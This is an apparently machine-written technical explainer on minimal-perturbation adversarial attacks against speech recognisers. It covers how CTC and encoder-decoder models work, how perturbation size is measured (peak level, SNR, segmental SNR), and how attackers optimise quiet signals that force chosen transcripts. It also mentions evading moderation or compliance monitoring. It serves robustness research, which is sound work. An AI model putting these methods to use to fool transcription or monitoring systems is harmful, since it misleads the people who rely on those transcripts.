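# Minimal-perturbation adversarial attacks on speech recognition

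## How speech recognisers work and how a small signal can mislead them

A speech recogniser is a computer model that turns recorded speech into text. An adversarial example is a recording that the recogniser transcribes wrongly because someone has added a computed signal to it, often one so quiet that a listener hardly notices. Researchers call the added signal the perturbation, δ, and the original recording x, so the adversarial example is x + δ. A minimal-perturbation attack searches for the smallest δ that produces a chosen kind of error. Researchers mainly use such attacks to measure how easily a model fails.

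Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) give a typical example in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*. The speaker in the original recording says "but you know more about that than i do sir". After the attack, the recogniser transcribes the recording as "yes my dear watson i have solved the mystery".

### From sound to frames

The recogniser receives the recording as a list of numbers. In most of this research, the list has 16,000 entries (samples) per second, each a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. If the sentence above lasts three seconds, x and δ are each lists of 48,000 numbers, and the attacker can choose every number in δ.

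A single sample carries almost no information about speech, so most recognisers cut the list of samples into short frames and measure how much energy each frame has at different pitches. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper, an open recogniser from OpenAI, uses a 25-millisecond window (400 samples) that moves forward 10 milliseconds at a time. At each position, Whisper computes the energy, on a logarithmic scale, in 80 frequency bands that follow the mel scale, which spaces pitches roughly as human hearing does. Three seconds of speech give about 300 frames. Whisper works on 30-second segments, each of which gives 3,000 frames. *DiCoW* (2025), which adapts Whisper to a single chosen speaker, explains that small sliding filters called convolution layers then halve that number. DeepSpeech, an older Mozilla recogniser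 used in much of the early attack work, has 50 frames a second, or 150 for the same three seconds. Some newer models learn their own features from the raw samples instead of using fixed frequency features.

The frames then pass through a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple curves. Training sets the chain's constants, called weights.

### Two ways of getting from frames to text

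The sentence has 42 characters, counting spaces, which DeepSpeech must find in 150 frames of audio. No labels show which frame belongs to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves and colleagues published in 2006, works without these labels. For each frame, the network assigns a probability to every letter, to the space, and to an extra symbol, the blank, which stands for no character.

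Picking one symbol per frame gives an alignment. To turn it into text, the recogniser merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the example "a a b blank blank b". Merging leaves "a b blank b", and deleting the blank leaves "abb". Without the blank, the two b's would merge into one. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) uses the example "hello", which would become "helo" without a blank between the l's.

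Many alignments reduce to the same text, and CTC adds them all up:

Pr(p | x) = Σ Pr(π | x), summed over every alignment π that reduces to the phrase p,

where Pr(π | x) is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to π's symbols, frame by frame. For 100 frames and a 50-character phrase there are about 10⁴⁰ alignments. The sum is still quick to compute, because an algorithm can merge partial alignments that have reached the same point in the phrase.

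As a toy example, suppose a recording has two frames, and in each frame "a" has probability 0.4 and the blank has 0.6. Three alignments reduce to "a": "a a" (0.16), "a blank" (0.24) and "blank a" (0.24). The transcript "a" therefore has probability 0.64, and the empty transcript has the remaining 0.36.

Whisper uses the other common design, the encoder-decoder. The encoder turns the frames into a sequence of vectors, h. The decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the probabilities for the next token as pᵢ = P(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎, h, c). They depend on the tokens already written, the encoded speech, and prompt tokens c that set the language and the task. The decoder takes each new token back in as input and stops when it produces an end-of-transcript token.

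The two designs differ in whether earlier output can influence later output. Hannun gives the example of a speaker saying "triple A", which a transcriber could write as "triple A" or as "AAA". After a first "A", the next letter should be another "A". A CTC network cannot use that fact, because it treats the symbols in different frames as independent once the audio is given. A decoder can use it because it conditions each token on the earlier ones, but this also means that one wrong token early on changes the context for everything after it.

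Both designs are still in use. As of March 2026, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists 32 open models with a token-by-token Transformer decoder, 12 that use a large language model as the decoder, and 26 with CTC. Another eight use transducers, which extend CTC so that predictions depend on earlier output. The most accurate model had a Transformer decoder. The best CTC model ranked 34th, but CTC models run much faster. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) builds both designs on the same encoder, one with a single linear layer and CTC, the other with a Transformer decoder.

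### Decoding and counting errors

Decoding turns the table of probabilities into a transcript. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame or, in an encoder-decoder, the most likely token at each step. In the toy case it picks the blank twice and outputs an empty transcript, although "a" is the more probable transcript by a wide margin. Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts, extends each of them, and drops the weakest. A wider beam takes more computing but misses fewer good transcripts. Radford and colleagues found beam search crucial for transcribing long recordings reliably. The decoding method also affects attacks. Some of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations yield the exact phrase under greedy decoding but only something close to it under beam search.

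The standard score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. Pizzi and colleagues give an example caused by background noise, with no attacker involved. The speaker said "to their sorrow they were soon undeceived", and the model transcribed this as "to their sorrow they were assumes under seats". The transcript has two substitutions and one insertion against seven reference words, so the WER is 3/7, or 43%. Because insertions count, the WER can exceed 100%.

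Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put current word error rates (WER) at around 2% for audiobooks read in English and as high as 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. WER can also count errors in a transcript that a person would accept, because of its punctuation or the way it writes a contraction. Radford and colleagues saw WER fall by up to half on some datasets after standardising the text. Anyone measuring the damage from an attack needs to do the same, or they will count some formatting differences as errors caused by the attack.

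### Following the error back to the samples

To find which changes to the audio help when searching for a perturbation, an attacker uses a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a given transcript. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that transcript. In the toy case, the loss for "a" is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45; it would be zero if the model were certain of "a". For an encoder-decoder, the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the individual tokens' probabilities.

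The slope of the loss for one audio sample is the change in the loss divided by the tiny change in the sample that caused it. The gradient is the list of slopes for all 48,000 samples in the three-second recording. Measuring them one by one would take 48,000 runs of the model, but backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train neural networks, finds them all in one backward pass. This works because every stage between the samples and the loss has a derivative: the frequency analysis, the logarithm, the network's layers, and the sums and products of CTC. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to multiply these derivatives together, working from the loss back to the audio. Developers use backpropagation to adjust the model's weights during training, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses it to adjust the audio.

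Decoding and WER are not part of this chain. If the probability of "a" in the first toy frame rises from 0.40 to 0.45, greedy decoding still outputs nothing and the WER stays the same, but the loss for "a" drops from 0.45 to 0.40. Attacks therefore use the loss as a guide and check the transcript separately. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) warned in *Houdini* that improving the CTC loss is not guaranteed to change the WER correspondingly, and that a strong correlation is the most anyone can expect.

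The gradient also helps explain why a quiet signal can be enough. For small changes, the loss moves by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope for sample i. If all the slopes have the same size g and the attacker moves every sample by a small amount ε in the direction that helps the attack, the effects add up to 48,000 × gε. Random noise of the same strength moves some samples in the wrong direction, so its effects partly cancel and typically total only √48,000 × gε, or about 219 × gε. In this idealised case, the computed signal is about 219 times as effective as noise at the same level. Real slopes are unequal, and the straight-line estimate holds only close to x; Carlini and Wagner found that it stops being accurate before a chosen phrase appears. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that plain linear classifiers have the same basic weakness, so it is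 not specific to deep networks.

### What counts as a successful attack

Computing a gradient through the model requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of its structure and weights. Testers deliberately give the attacker this advantage, because their findings about how a model can fail should not depend on its weights staying secret. Most of these tests also feed the altered file directly to the model, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between.

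A targeted attack succeeds only if the transcript is a phrase chosen in advance, like the Watson sentence. An untargeted attack succeeds with any sufficiently wrong transcript. WER can measure both, but against different references. The Watson transcript has a WER of 100% against what the speaker said and zero against the attacker's target, so a low WER can mean a successful attack.

Researchers disagree about how much untargeted attacks matter. Carlini and Wagner thought them usually uninteresting, since making a recogniser misspell "sentence" does little for an adversary. *TransferBreaker* (2026) argues that they do matter, because someone trying to evade moderation, keyword search or compliance monitoring only needs the transcript to be unreliable. Untargeted attacks are also useful for measuring robustness. A targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one if its target is wrong enough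 to count, so the smallest untargeted perturbation can never be larger than the smallest such targeted one. A model proven to keep its correct transcript against every perturbation up to some size would therefore also be safe from targeted attacks up to that size.

Research on adversarial attacks began with image classifiers. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues used an optimiser that estimates curvature to make classifiers fail with changes that, on some datasets, people could not see. In 2017 Cisse and colleagues attacked a CTC speech recogniser modelled on DeepSpeech 2. In a listening test, people told the altered recordings from the originals only 53.73% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their targeted attacks partly succeeded, but only when the target sounded like the original. When they tried to turn "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" into "a green thank saint frenzier",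 the model produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded quite different, the model still made mistakes, but not the intended ones.

Carlini and Wagner removed that limit a year later. They could make DeepSpeech transcribe a recording as any phrase they chose, and they counted only exact matches as successes. Their attack is still a standard test. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) used it on CTC and encoder-decoder models, including Whisper, in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*.

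### Why testers look for the smallest change

An adversarial example is informative because the change to the audio is small. If δ could be any size, it could be the difference between x and a recording of somebody saying the Watson sentence. Then x + δ would be the Watson recording, and the recogniser would transcribe it correctly, which would reveal nothing about the model's weaknesses.

Testers can also compare the size of the smallest successful perturbation across recordings and models. Pizzi and colleagues do this, treating a model as more robust if the attack needs a louder perturbation to succeed. But a search returns only the smallest perturbation it found, and a smaller one may exist. A large result can therefore come from a robust model or from a poor search.

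## How the size of an audio change is measured

Researchers measure a perturbation by its largest sample or by its total energy, and usually compare the result with the loudness of the speech. Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the measure, so "the smallest perturbation" means little without a stated measure.

### Peak, energy and decibels

The largest-sample norm is the biggest change to any one sample, up or down:

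‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

The L∞ norm of an audio perturbation is the largest change made to any sample, so it is the same whether the attacker changes one sample by that amount or all of them. Image researchers use it to measure the largest change to any pixel, and Carlini and Wagner adopted this convention for audio.

The Euclidean norm takes in every sample:

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

The square of a perturbation's Euclidean norm is its energy, the sum of its squared samples. A short burst and a long, faint hiss can have the same norm because the sum doesn't depend on when the energy occurs. The norm also grows with the length of the recording, and noise at a steady level has twice the norm if it lasts four times as long.

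Both norms ignore the speech. *WaveGuard* (2021), which tests defences against these attacks, starts with perturbations of up to 500 units on the 16-bit scale. That is 5% of the peak of a recording that reaches 10,000, but 25% of the peak of one that reaches only 2,000. Researchers therefore often report a ratio in decibels (dB), where 20 dB is a factor of ten in sample size and 6 dB is about a factor of two. The relative peak level compares the two largest samples:

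L = 20 log₁₀(max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|)

At −20 dB, the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the speech's peak. L depends only on the peak sample of each signal, so if a knock on a door doubles the recording's peak, L drops by 6 dB even though the perturbation δ is unchanged.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares energies:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(Σ xᵢ² / Σ δᵢ²) = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) prefer SNR to limits on a norm because the ear responds to energy rather than to the size of single samples. That is a good argument against the largest-sample norm, but not against the Euclidean norm, because SNR compares the Euclidean norm of the perturbation with that of the speech. For a given recording, a limit on SNR therefore also limits the perturbation's Euclidean norm, and vice versa. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly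 Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) gives the limit as ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₂ × 10^(−s/20) for an SNR of at least s dB.

### A hiss and a click

Suppose a one-second speech clip has 16,000 samples, a peak of 10,000 and a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 1,500. The RMS level is the square root of the average squared sample. One perturbation adds or subtracts 282 at every sample, which sounds like a hiss. Another changes only one sample by 282, which makes a click.

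The hiss and the click both have a largest sample of 282, so both have a relative peak level of 20 log₁₀(282/10,000), or −31 dB. But the hiss has much more energy. Its Euclidean norm is 282 × √16,000, or about 35,700, while the click's is 282. The SNR is 20 log₁₀(1,500/282), or 14.5 dB, for the hiss and 56.6 dB for the click.

Among all perturbations with a largest sample of 282, the hiss has the highest possible energy and the click has the lowest. A perturbation with a relative peak level of −31 dB on this recording can therefore have any SNR from 14.5 to 56.6 dB.

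Two measures can also rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. A hiss of ±100 has a relative peak level of −40 dB, against −20 dB for a click of 1,000, so the hiss is much smaller by peak. But the click is smaller by SNR, at 45.6 dB against 23.5 dB for the hiss. An attacker who minimises the peak and one who minimises the energy may therefore end up with different perturbations, each the smallest by the measure used to find it.

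Peak level and signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can rank perturbations differently. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) compares two ways of computing one perturbation that fools a sound classifier on many clips. In its untargeted tests, one method gave quieter perturbations by relative peak level, while the other gave a slightly better average SNR.

What separates the two measures is how peaky each signal is. Engineers call this the crest factor, C: the peak divided by the RMS level, in decibels. It links the two figures exactly:

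SNR = −L − C(speech) + C(perturbation)

The speech in the example has a crest factor of 16.5 dB, the hiss 0 dB and the click 42 dB. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports a relative peak level of −46.92 dB, using the sign convention here, and an SNR of 31.9 dB for the same set of attacks on DeepSpeech. The 15 dB difference in magnitude means that the speech had a crest factor on average 15 dB higher than the perturbations did, so the perturbations were much more like the hiss than the click.

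### Noise in the pauses

SNR adds up the whole recording before it divides, so it ignores whether the noise falls under loud speech or in a gap between words. Segmental SNR divides first. It cuts the recording into M short frames, finds the SNR of each, and averages the results:

SNRseg = (1/M) Σ 10 log₁₀(energy of x in frame m / energy of δ in frame m)

Suppose that the speaker in the example talks for 0.7 seconds and pauses for 0.3. This much silence is ordinary. The median clip in *Neyshekar* (2026), a collection of 62,279 clips of people reading Persian aloud, is 30% silent, mostly at the beginning and end. Suppose also that the pause contains faint background sound with an RMS level of 15, and that the talking stays at a steady level. The talking must then have an RMS level of about 1,793 to keep the overall level at 1,500.

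The hiss has an SNR of 16.1 dB in the talking frames and −25.5 dB in the pause. Averaging over all frames gives a segmental SNR of 3.6 dB, compared with an ordinary SNR of 14.5 dB. Removing the hiss from the pause raises the ordinary SNR by only 1.5 dB, because 70% of the noise energy remains in the talking frames.

Segmental SNR reacts so strongly because it averages logarithms, which amounts to taking a geometric mean of the ratios. Vondrášek and Pollák (2005), in *Methods for Speech SNR estimation*, count this as a numerical weakness, since a few frames with extreme ratios can change the result greatly. An unperturbed frame has an SNR of plus infinity, and a perturbed frame of digital silence (original samples of exactly zero) has an SNR of minus infinity.

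Researchers calculate segmental SNR in different ways. One implementation on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, limits each frame's SNR to between −10 and 35 dB. With those limits, the hiss scores 8.2 dB, or 21.7 dB once the attacker removes it from the pause. Vondrášek and Pollák average only the frames that contain speech, which excludes noise in pauses and gives 16.1 dB in both cases. Pizzi and colleagues average over the entire signal. The same hiss on the same recording can therefore have a segmental SNR of 3.6, 8.2 or 16.1 dB. Frame lengths also differ. *Towards Environmental Preference Based Speech Enhancement For Individualised Multi-Modal Hearing Aids* (2024) gives 15 to 20 milliseconds, while the Hugging Face code uses 30.

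Without limits, the result also depends on how quiet the pause originally was. If its RMS level is 1 instead of 15, the segmental SNR of the hiss drops from 3.6 to −3.5 dB, although both backgrounds are extremely faint. In about two thirds of the *Neyshekar* clips, the recording equipment or its software had reduced the pauses to the lowest level the file format can hold. Differences in segmental SNR between collections of recordings may therefore partly reflect differences in recording equipment.

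Still, a single figure for the whole clip can hide problematic noise in pauses. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, computed perturbations that each fool a keyword recogniser on many recordings of one spoken command. The average relative peak level was below −40 dB for every command, under the −32 dB that earlier work had treated as acceptable. They then split each recording into the stretch that held 95% of its energy and the background around it, and compared average sample magnitudes instead of peaks. In the background, the relative level was above −32 dB for most recordings and above −20 dB for about half.

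The demonstration page for *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* lists two measurements of the perturbation in individual clips. The perturbation in one clip measures −30 dB by the usual method and −13 dB by the paper's method. The perturbation in another measures −32 dB and −7 dB, so it is quieter than the first by the usual method but louder by the paper's.

None of these measures accounts for pitch or for how well speech masks a noise. Pizzi and colleagues use segmental SNR partly because it follows human hearing more closely than ordinary SNR. But Voran (1999) warned in *Objective Estimation of Perceived Speech Quality, Part I* that both often correlate poorly with the perceived quality of coded speech.

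### Padding and measuring windows

Adding a second of digital silence to the end of the recording does not change either norm, the relative peak level or the SNR, provided the perturbation is also zero there. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) divides each energy by the number of samples, but its SNR is also unchanged because both averages fall by the same factor. Segmental SNR becomes zero divided by zero in the new frames, so its value depends on how the software handles that case.

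If the hiss continues through the added second, the largest sample stays at 282 and the relative peak level at −31 dB, but the Euclidean norm rises by 41% and the SNR falls by 3 dB to 11.5 dB. Segmental SNR with the −10 dB limit falls from 8.2 to −0.9 dB. If a three-second clip were padded to the 30 seconds that Whisper takes in, with hiss throughout, the SNR would fall by 10 dB. Telephone engineers avoid part of this problem by fixing the speech level before they add silence. For example, a test procedure from 3GPP, a standards body for mobile networks, scales the speech using a standard speech-level meter, then inserts two seconds of silence.

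The measured size also depends on which audio counts as "the signal". Xie and colleagues perturb a three-second window and compare the energy of δ with that of the speech in that window alone. Their 20 dB limit would be 25.2 dB if they measured the same perturbation against ten seconds of equally loud speech. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) compares δ with a mixture of speech and background noise. When the speech and noise are equally strong, the resulting ratio is about 3 dB higher than it would be for the speech alone.

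### Signs, scales and misprints

Carlini and Wagner subtract the level of the speech from the level of the perturbation, so their relative peak levels are negative and a lower number means a quieter perturbation. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) does the same. Pizzi and colleagues do the reverse, so a higher number means a quieter perturbation. Liu and colleagues also use positive numbers, and list Carlini and Wagner's average of −38 dB as 38. A positive relative peak level is easy to mistake for an SNR, especially in a table that has both.

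Several papers, including Carlini and Wagner's, write the peak as the maximum of xᵢ without the absolute-value bars. Taken literally, this formula ignores every negative sample, so a perturbation that rises to 282 and dips to −400 would have a peak of 282, which is 3 dB too low. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) has a different error in its decibel formula, which divides the intensity of the altered recording, rather than of the perturbation, by that of the original. For the hiss, this would typically give about 0.15 dB, and any quieter perturbation would give a value even closer to zero. The paper describes its values as mostly negative, so the intended quantity was probably the level of the perturbation.

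Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, print the SNR as log₁₀(20‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂), with the 20 inside the logarithm. That formula would give 2.0 for the hiss and 4.1 for the click. But their limit on the perturbation, ‖x‖₂/10^(SNR/20), follows from the standard formula, and the SNRs they report, from 14 to 40 dB, only make sense with that formula. Their Whisper paper, *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), correctly puts the 20 outside the logarithm. Readers can treat the formula in the first paper as a misprint and use the published values unchanged.

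The scale of the samples can also mislead, because some software stores them as 16-bit whole numbers and some as fractions between −1 and 1. Olivier and Raj's limits of 0.005 and 0.0015 for attacks on Whisper correspond to about 164 and 49 units on the 16-bit scale.

A reported SNR may also be a limit rather than a measurement. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection* scales most of its harmless comparison noises to exactly the target SNR but only caps the level of its Gaussian noise, so that noise can be quieter than the reported SNR implies.

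### Which figures can be compared

The table gives the conversions, with the one-second recording as the example where one is needed.

| Published figure | Conversion | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sample on a scale from −1 to 1 | Multiply by 32,768: 0.005 becomes 164 | Nothing |
| Largest sample in 16-bit units | 20 log₁₀(largest sample / speech peak): 282 becomes −31 dB | Peak of the speech |
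| Positive relative peak level | Change the sign: 46.92 becomes −46.92 dB | Nothing |
| SNR from energies, mean powers or Euclidean norms | None; the values are identical | The same stretch of audio |
| SNR of s dB | Euclidean norm = speech norm × 10^(−s/20) | Euclidean norm of the speech |
| Relative peak level L | SNR = −L − C(speech) + C(perturbation) | Crest factors of both signals |
| SNR or relative peak level | No formula gives segmental SNR | Both waveforms and the frame rules |

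Relative peak levels can be compared if they use the same sign convention, and SNRs can be compared if they cover the same kind of stretch of audio. In both cases, the recordings need to be the same or very similar. Segmental SNRs also need the same frame length, limits and treatment of pauses.

Subtracting a fixed number of decibels does not convert one measure into another. Pizzi and colleagues report average relative peak level and average segmental SNR for twelve models, and the gap between the two averages ranges from 15.5 to 27.4 dB.

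A limit on a perturbation's largest sample guarantees a minimum SNR for a given recording, because the perturbation's RMS level can never exceed its peak. In the example, every perturbation within ±282 has an SNR of at least 14.5 dB. A minimum SNR limits the peak only very weakly, because all of the perturbation's energy could be in one loud click.

An SNR is an estimate of the smallest perturbation that works only if the tester fixed the attack's goal and measured the SNR at which the attack reached it. In their Whisper paper, Olivier and Raj do this for targeted attacks, where they require the exact phrase and report the SNR at which they got it. For some untargeted attacks, they instead fix the SNR in advance, at 40 dB for example, and report the resulting word error rate.

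## The smallest change as an optimisation problem

Once a tester has chosen a measure of size and a definition of success, finding the smallest perturbation is a constrained optimisation problem. For a targeted attack, the problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that C(x + δ) = t and every sample of x + δ lies between −M and M

Here C(x + δ) is the transcript the recogniser produces, t is the target phrase, and M is the largest value a sample can take. Carlini and Wagner use this form for speech, with the relative peak level as the measure of size and M = 2¹⁵. The peak of the speech is fixed during the search, so minimising the relative peak level also minimises the largest-sample norm. For untargeted attacks, *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition* (Biolková and Nguyen, 2022) replaces the condition on the transcript with C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), so any change to the transcript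 counts as a success.

### Fixed budgets and penalties

Many attacks solve a different problem, because the condition on the model's output is awkward to enforce. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, explain the difficulty for image classifiers. An attacker who exceeds a size limit can simply scale the perturbation back down, but no such simple correction turns a failed perturbation into a successful one. The fixed-budget problem therefore makes the size the limit and the loss the goal:

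maximise loss(x + δ, y) such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where y is the correct transcript. A targeted attacker minimises the loss for t instead. The solution does the most damage possible within the budget ε, as measured by the loss, but a much quieter perturbation might also have caused an error. Olivier and Raj use this form for one of their untargeted attacks. When they limit the Euclidean norm, they calculate ε for each recording from a chosen SNR, and when they limit the largest sample, they set ε directly.

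The penalty form has no hard condition on the transcript. It adds size and loss together:

minimise ½‖δ‖² + c × loss(x + δ, t)

The constant c sets how much extra loudness the attacker will accept for a given drop in the loss. The ½ only rescales c and simplifies the derivatives.

An attacker can search for the smallest successful perturbation by solving the fixed-budget problem at different values of ε. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so there is a single threshold below which no perturbation succeeds. The attacker can try the midpoint of a range of budgets, discard the half that the result rules out, and repeat. Ten rounds narrow the range by a factor of 1,024. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) instead adjusts ε during a single run, raising it while the attack fails and lowering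 it once the attack succeeds. Either search can miss the exact threshold, because practical attacks aren't guaranteed to find a successful perturbation when one exists.

Searching over c works because a perturbation that minimises the penalty total for some c is also the smallest that reaches its particular loss. Any smaller perturbation with the same or a lower loss would have a lower total. The attacker can therefore vary c until the loss is just low enough for the attack to succeed. The search can still miss the smallest successful perturbation, because when the trade-off between size and loss is not convex, a small change in c can make the loss jump past the level needed.

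The best c also varies between inputs. In an attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, Rony and colleagues found that it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) avoids fixing c in advance by solving a series of penalty-like problems. Carlini and Wagner combine the penalty with a budget. They minimise the total under a loose limit on the peak, tighten the limit after each success, and stop when they can no longer find a solution.

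Solving the minimum-size problem for each recording lets a tester calculate the share of recordings that survive at any budget ε, which is the share whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots this share against ε as a robustness–perturbation curve. A fixed-budget attack gives only one point on the curve per run.

### A linear example

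Suppose a recording has only two samples, and the model's score for the correct transcript exceeds its score for a wrong one by

G(δ) = 10 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂

Without a perturbation, the score gap G is 10. The recogniser outputs the wrong transcript once G falls below zero, so we look for the smallest perturbation that brings G to zero. The two transcripts tie at exactly zero, so a real attack has to go very slightly further.

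The sum 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ can never be larger in magnitude than √(3² + 4²) = 5 times the Euclidean norm of δ. Closing a gap of 10 therefore takes a norm of at least 10/5 = 2. Only a perturbation pointing directly against the weights (3, 4) achieves this:

δ = −(10/25) × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6)

If the attacker instead minimises the largest change to any sample, the weights determine only the direction in which each sample moves, and both samples move by the same amount. Moving both down by ε reduces the gap by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the smallest sufficient ε is 10/7, or about 1.43. Each solution is slightly worse by the other measure, since the Euclidean solution has a largest change of 1.6 and the largest-change solution has a Euclidean norm of 2.02.

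*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general formulas. For a linear model with weights w, the smallest Euclidean norm of the perturbation is g/‖w‖₂, and the largest change to any sample can be as small as g/Σ|wᵢ|. The limits on the samples can raise both minimums. If the second sample could fall by only 1 before reaching −M, the first would have to fall by 2, and the Euclidean norm would rise to 2.24.

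The other two forms lead to the same Euclidean answer. A budget of ε can reduce the gap by at most 5ε, so the smallest budget that closes the gap of 10 is ε = 2. In the penalty form, with G itself as the loss, a step of length s against the weights gives an objective of ½s² + c(10 − 5s), which is lowest at s = 5c. With c = 0.2 the step has length 1 and the attack fails, with c = 0.8 it has length 4, twice what is needed, and only c = 0.4 gives length 2. But if the loss stays at zero once the attack has succeeded, a longer step only increases the objective, so every c of 0.4 or more gives a step of length 2.

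The formulas also show why each sample can change so little in a long recording. Suppose g is still 10 but every weight is 0.00001 per unit on the 16-bit scale. An attacker who could change only one sample would have to move it by a million units, far more than the format can hold. If the attacker changes all 48,000 samples of a three-second recording, each has to move by only 10/0.48, or about 21 units. For speech with a peak of 10,000, that is a relative peak level of −54 dB. With N equal weights, the largest change to any sample falls as 1/N, while the Euclidean norm of the change falls only as 1/√N. This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that the longer the original phrase was, the easier it was to make DeepSpeech transcribe it as a given target.

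### When the boundary is curved

In a real recogniser G is curved, and no formula gives the smallest perturbation. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for classifiers, and that solving it exactly takes far too much computation for large, normally trained networks. For the Euclidean norm, two conditions can still show that a candidate is not the smallest, if it lies on the boundary G = 0 and none of its samples is at its limit.

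The first is that the perturbation must be parallel to the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary:

δ = −λ∇G(x + δ), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is 0.4 in the linear example, the same as the correct c. If the perturbation did not meet the boundary at a right angle, the attacker could move along the boundary and get closer to x while the attack still succeeded.

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) used this to test attacks on an image classifier. Perturbations from the DeepFool attack could typically be shrunk by almost a tenth and still work, so they had overshot the boundary. Many also deviated from the direction of the normal. Variants that also correct the direction reduced the median norm from 0.15 to as little as 0.10.

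The second condition concerns curvature. For every direction s that runs along the boundary,

sᵀ(I + λH)s ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of G. If the attacker moves a small distance α along the boundary in a direction s of length 1, ½‖δ‖² changes by about ½α²(1 + λsᵀHs). The 1 is the cost of moving sideways, which by itself always makes the perturbation longer. The other term comes from the bend in the boundary, which can bring it back towards x. If the bend outweighs the sideways movement in any direction, there is a smaller successful perturbation nearby. Cartis, in *Proof of Second Order Necessary Optimality Conditions for Constrained Problems*, proves the general theorem by following a path of this kind.

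Let u be the distance moved towards the boundary and v the distance moved sideways, and suppose G = 10 − 5u − 2v². The point u = 2, v = 0 is on the boundary and meets the first condition with λ = 0.4. But the Hessian in the sideways direction is −4, so the test gives 1 + 0.4 × (−4) = −0.6, which is negative, and the condition fails. After a sideways move of 1, the boundary is at u = 1.6, and the perturbation has length 1.89 instead of 2. If the boundary curves less, as with G = 10 − 5u − ½v², the test gives +0.6, and the same sideways move lengthens the perturbation to 2.15.

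Geometrically, the boundary must not curve around x more tightly than a sphere centred on x that just touches it. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) states that where the nearest part of the boundary curves around x, its radius of curvature must exceed its distance from x. The distance is 2 in both examples, and the radius is 1.25 in the failing one and 5 in the other. A boundary that curves away from x always meets this condition. Paiton and colleagues measured image classifiers and found that the boundary curved around the input in some directions and away from it in others at every boundary point they examined.

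Curvature on the way to the boundary also affects the distance. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) derives how far an attacker must go when the slope steepens along the path. In the linear example, the slope starts at 5 and the distance is 2. If the slope grew by 5 for each unit travelled, the paper's formula would give a distance of 1.24.

A perturbation that passes both tests may still be only locally smallest, because the tests compare it only with its immediate neighbours. Another part of the boundary may be closer to x.

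### What makes speech harder

The transcript changes in jumps, so the condition C(x + δ) = t provides no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner report that standard gradient descent works poorly on the problem in this form. A transcript also results from many decisions rather than one.

With CTC and greedy decoding, an attacker could choose one alignment of the target and require its symbol to have the highest probability in every frame. For three seconds of audio in DeepSpeech, that means 150 score gaps instead of one. At the smallest perturbation for that alignment, several of these gaps may be zero at once. The perturbation is then a sum of several normals, each weighted by its own multiplier. The curvature condition still applies, but *On a conjecture in second-order optimality conditions* (2017) states it only for directions at right angles to the gradients of all the active constraints.

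But any alignment that reduces to the target would work, and the number of such alignments grows exponentially with length. The true minimum is the smallest perturbation across all of them. Carlini and Wagner considered trying every alignment computationally prohibitive, so they kept the one from a first attack and looked for a quieter perturbation that produced the same alignment. A different alignment might have allowed an even quieter perturbation.

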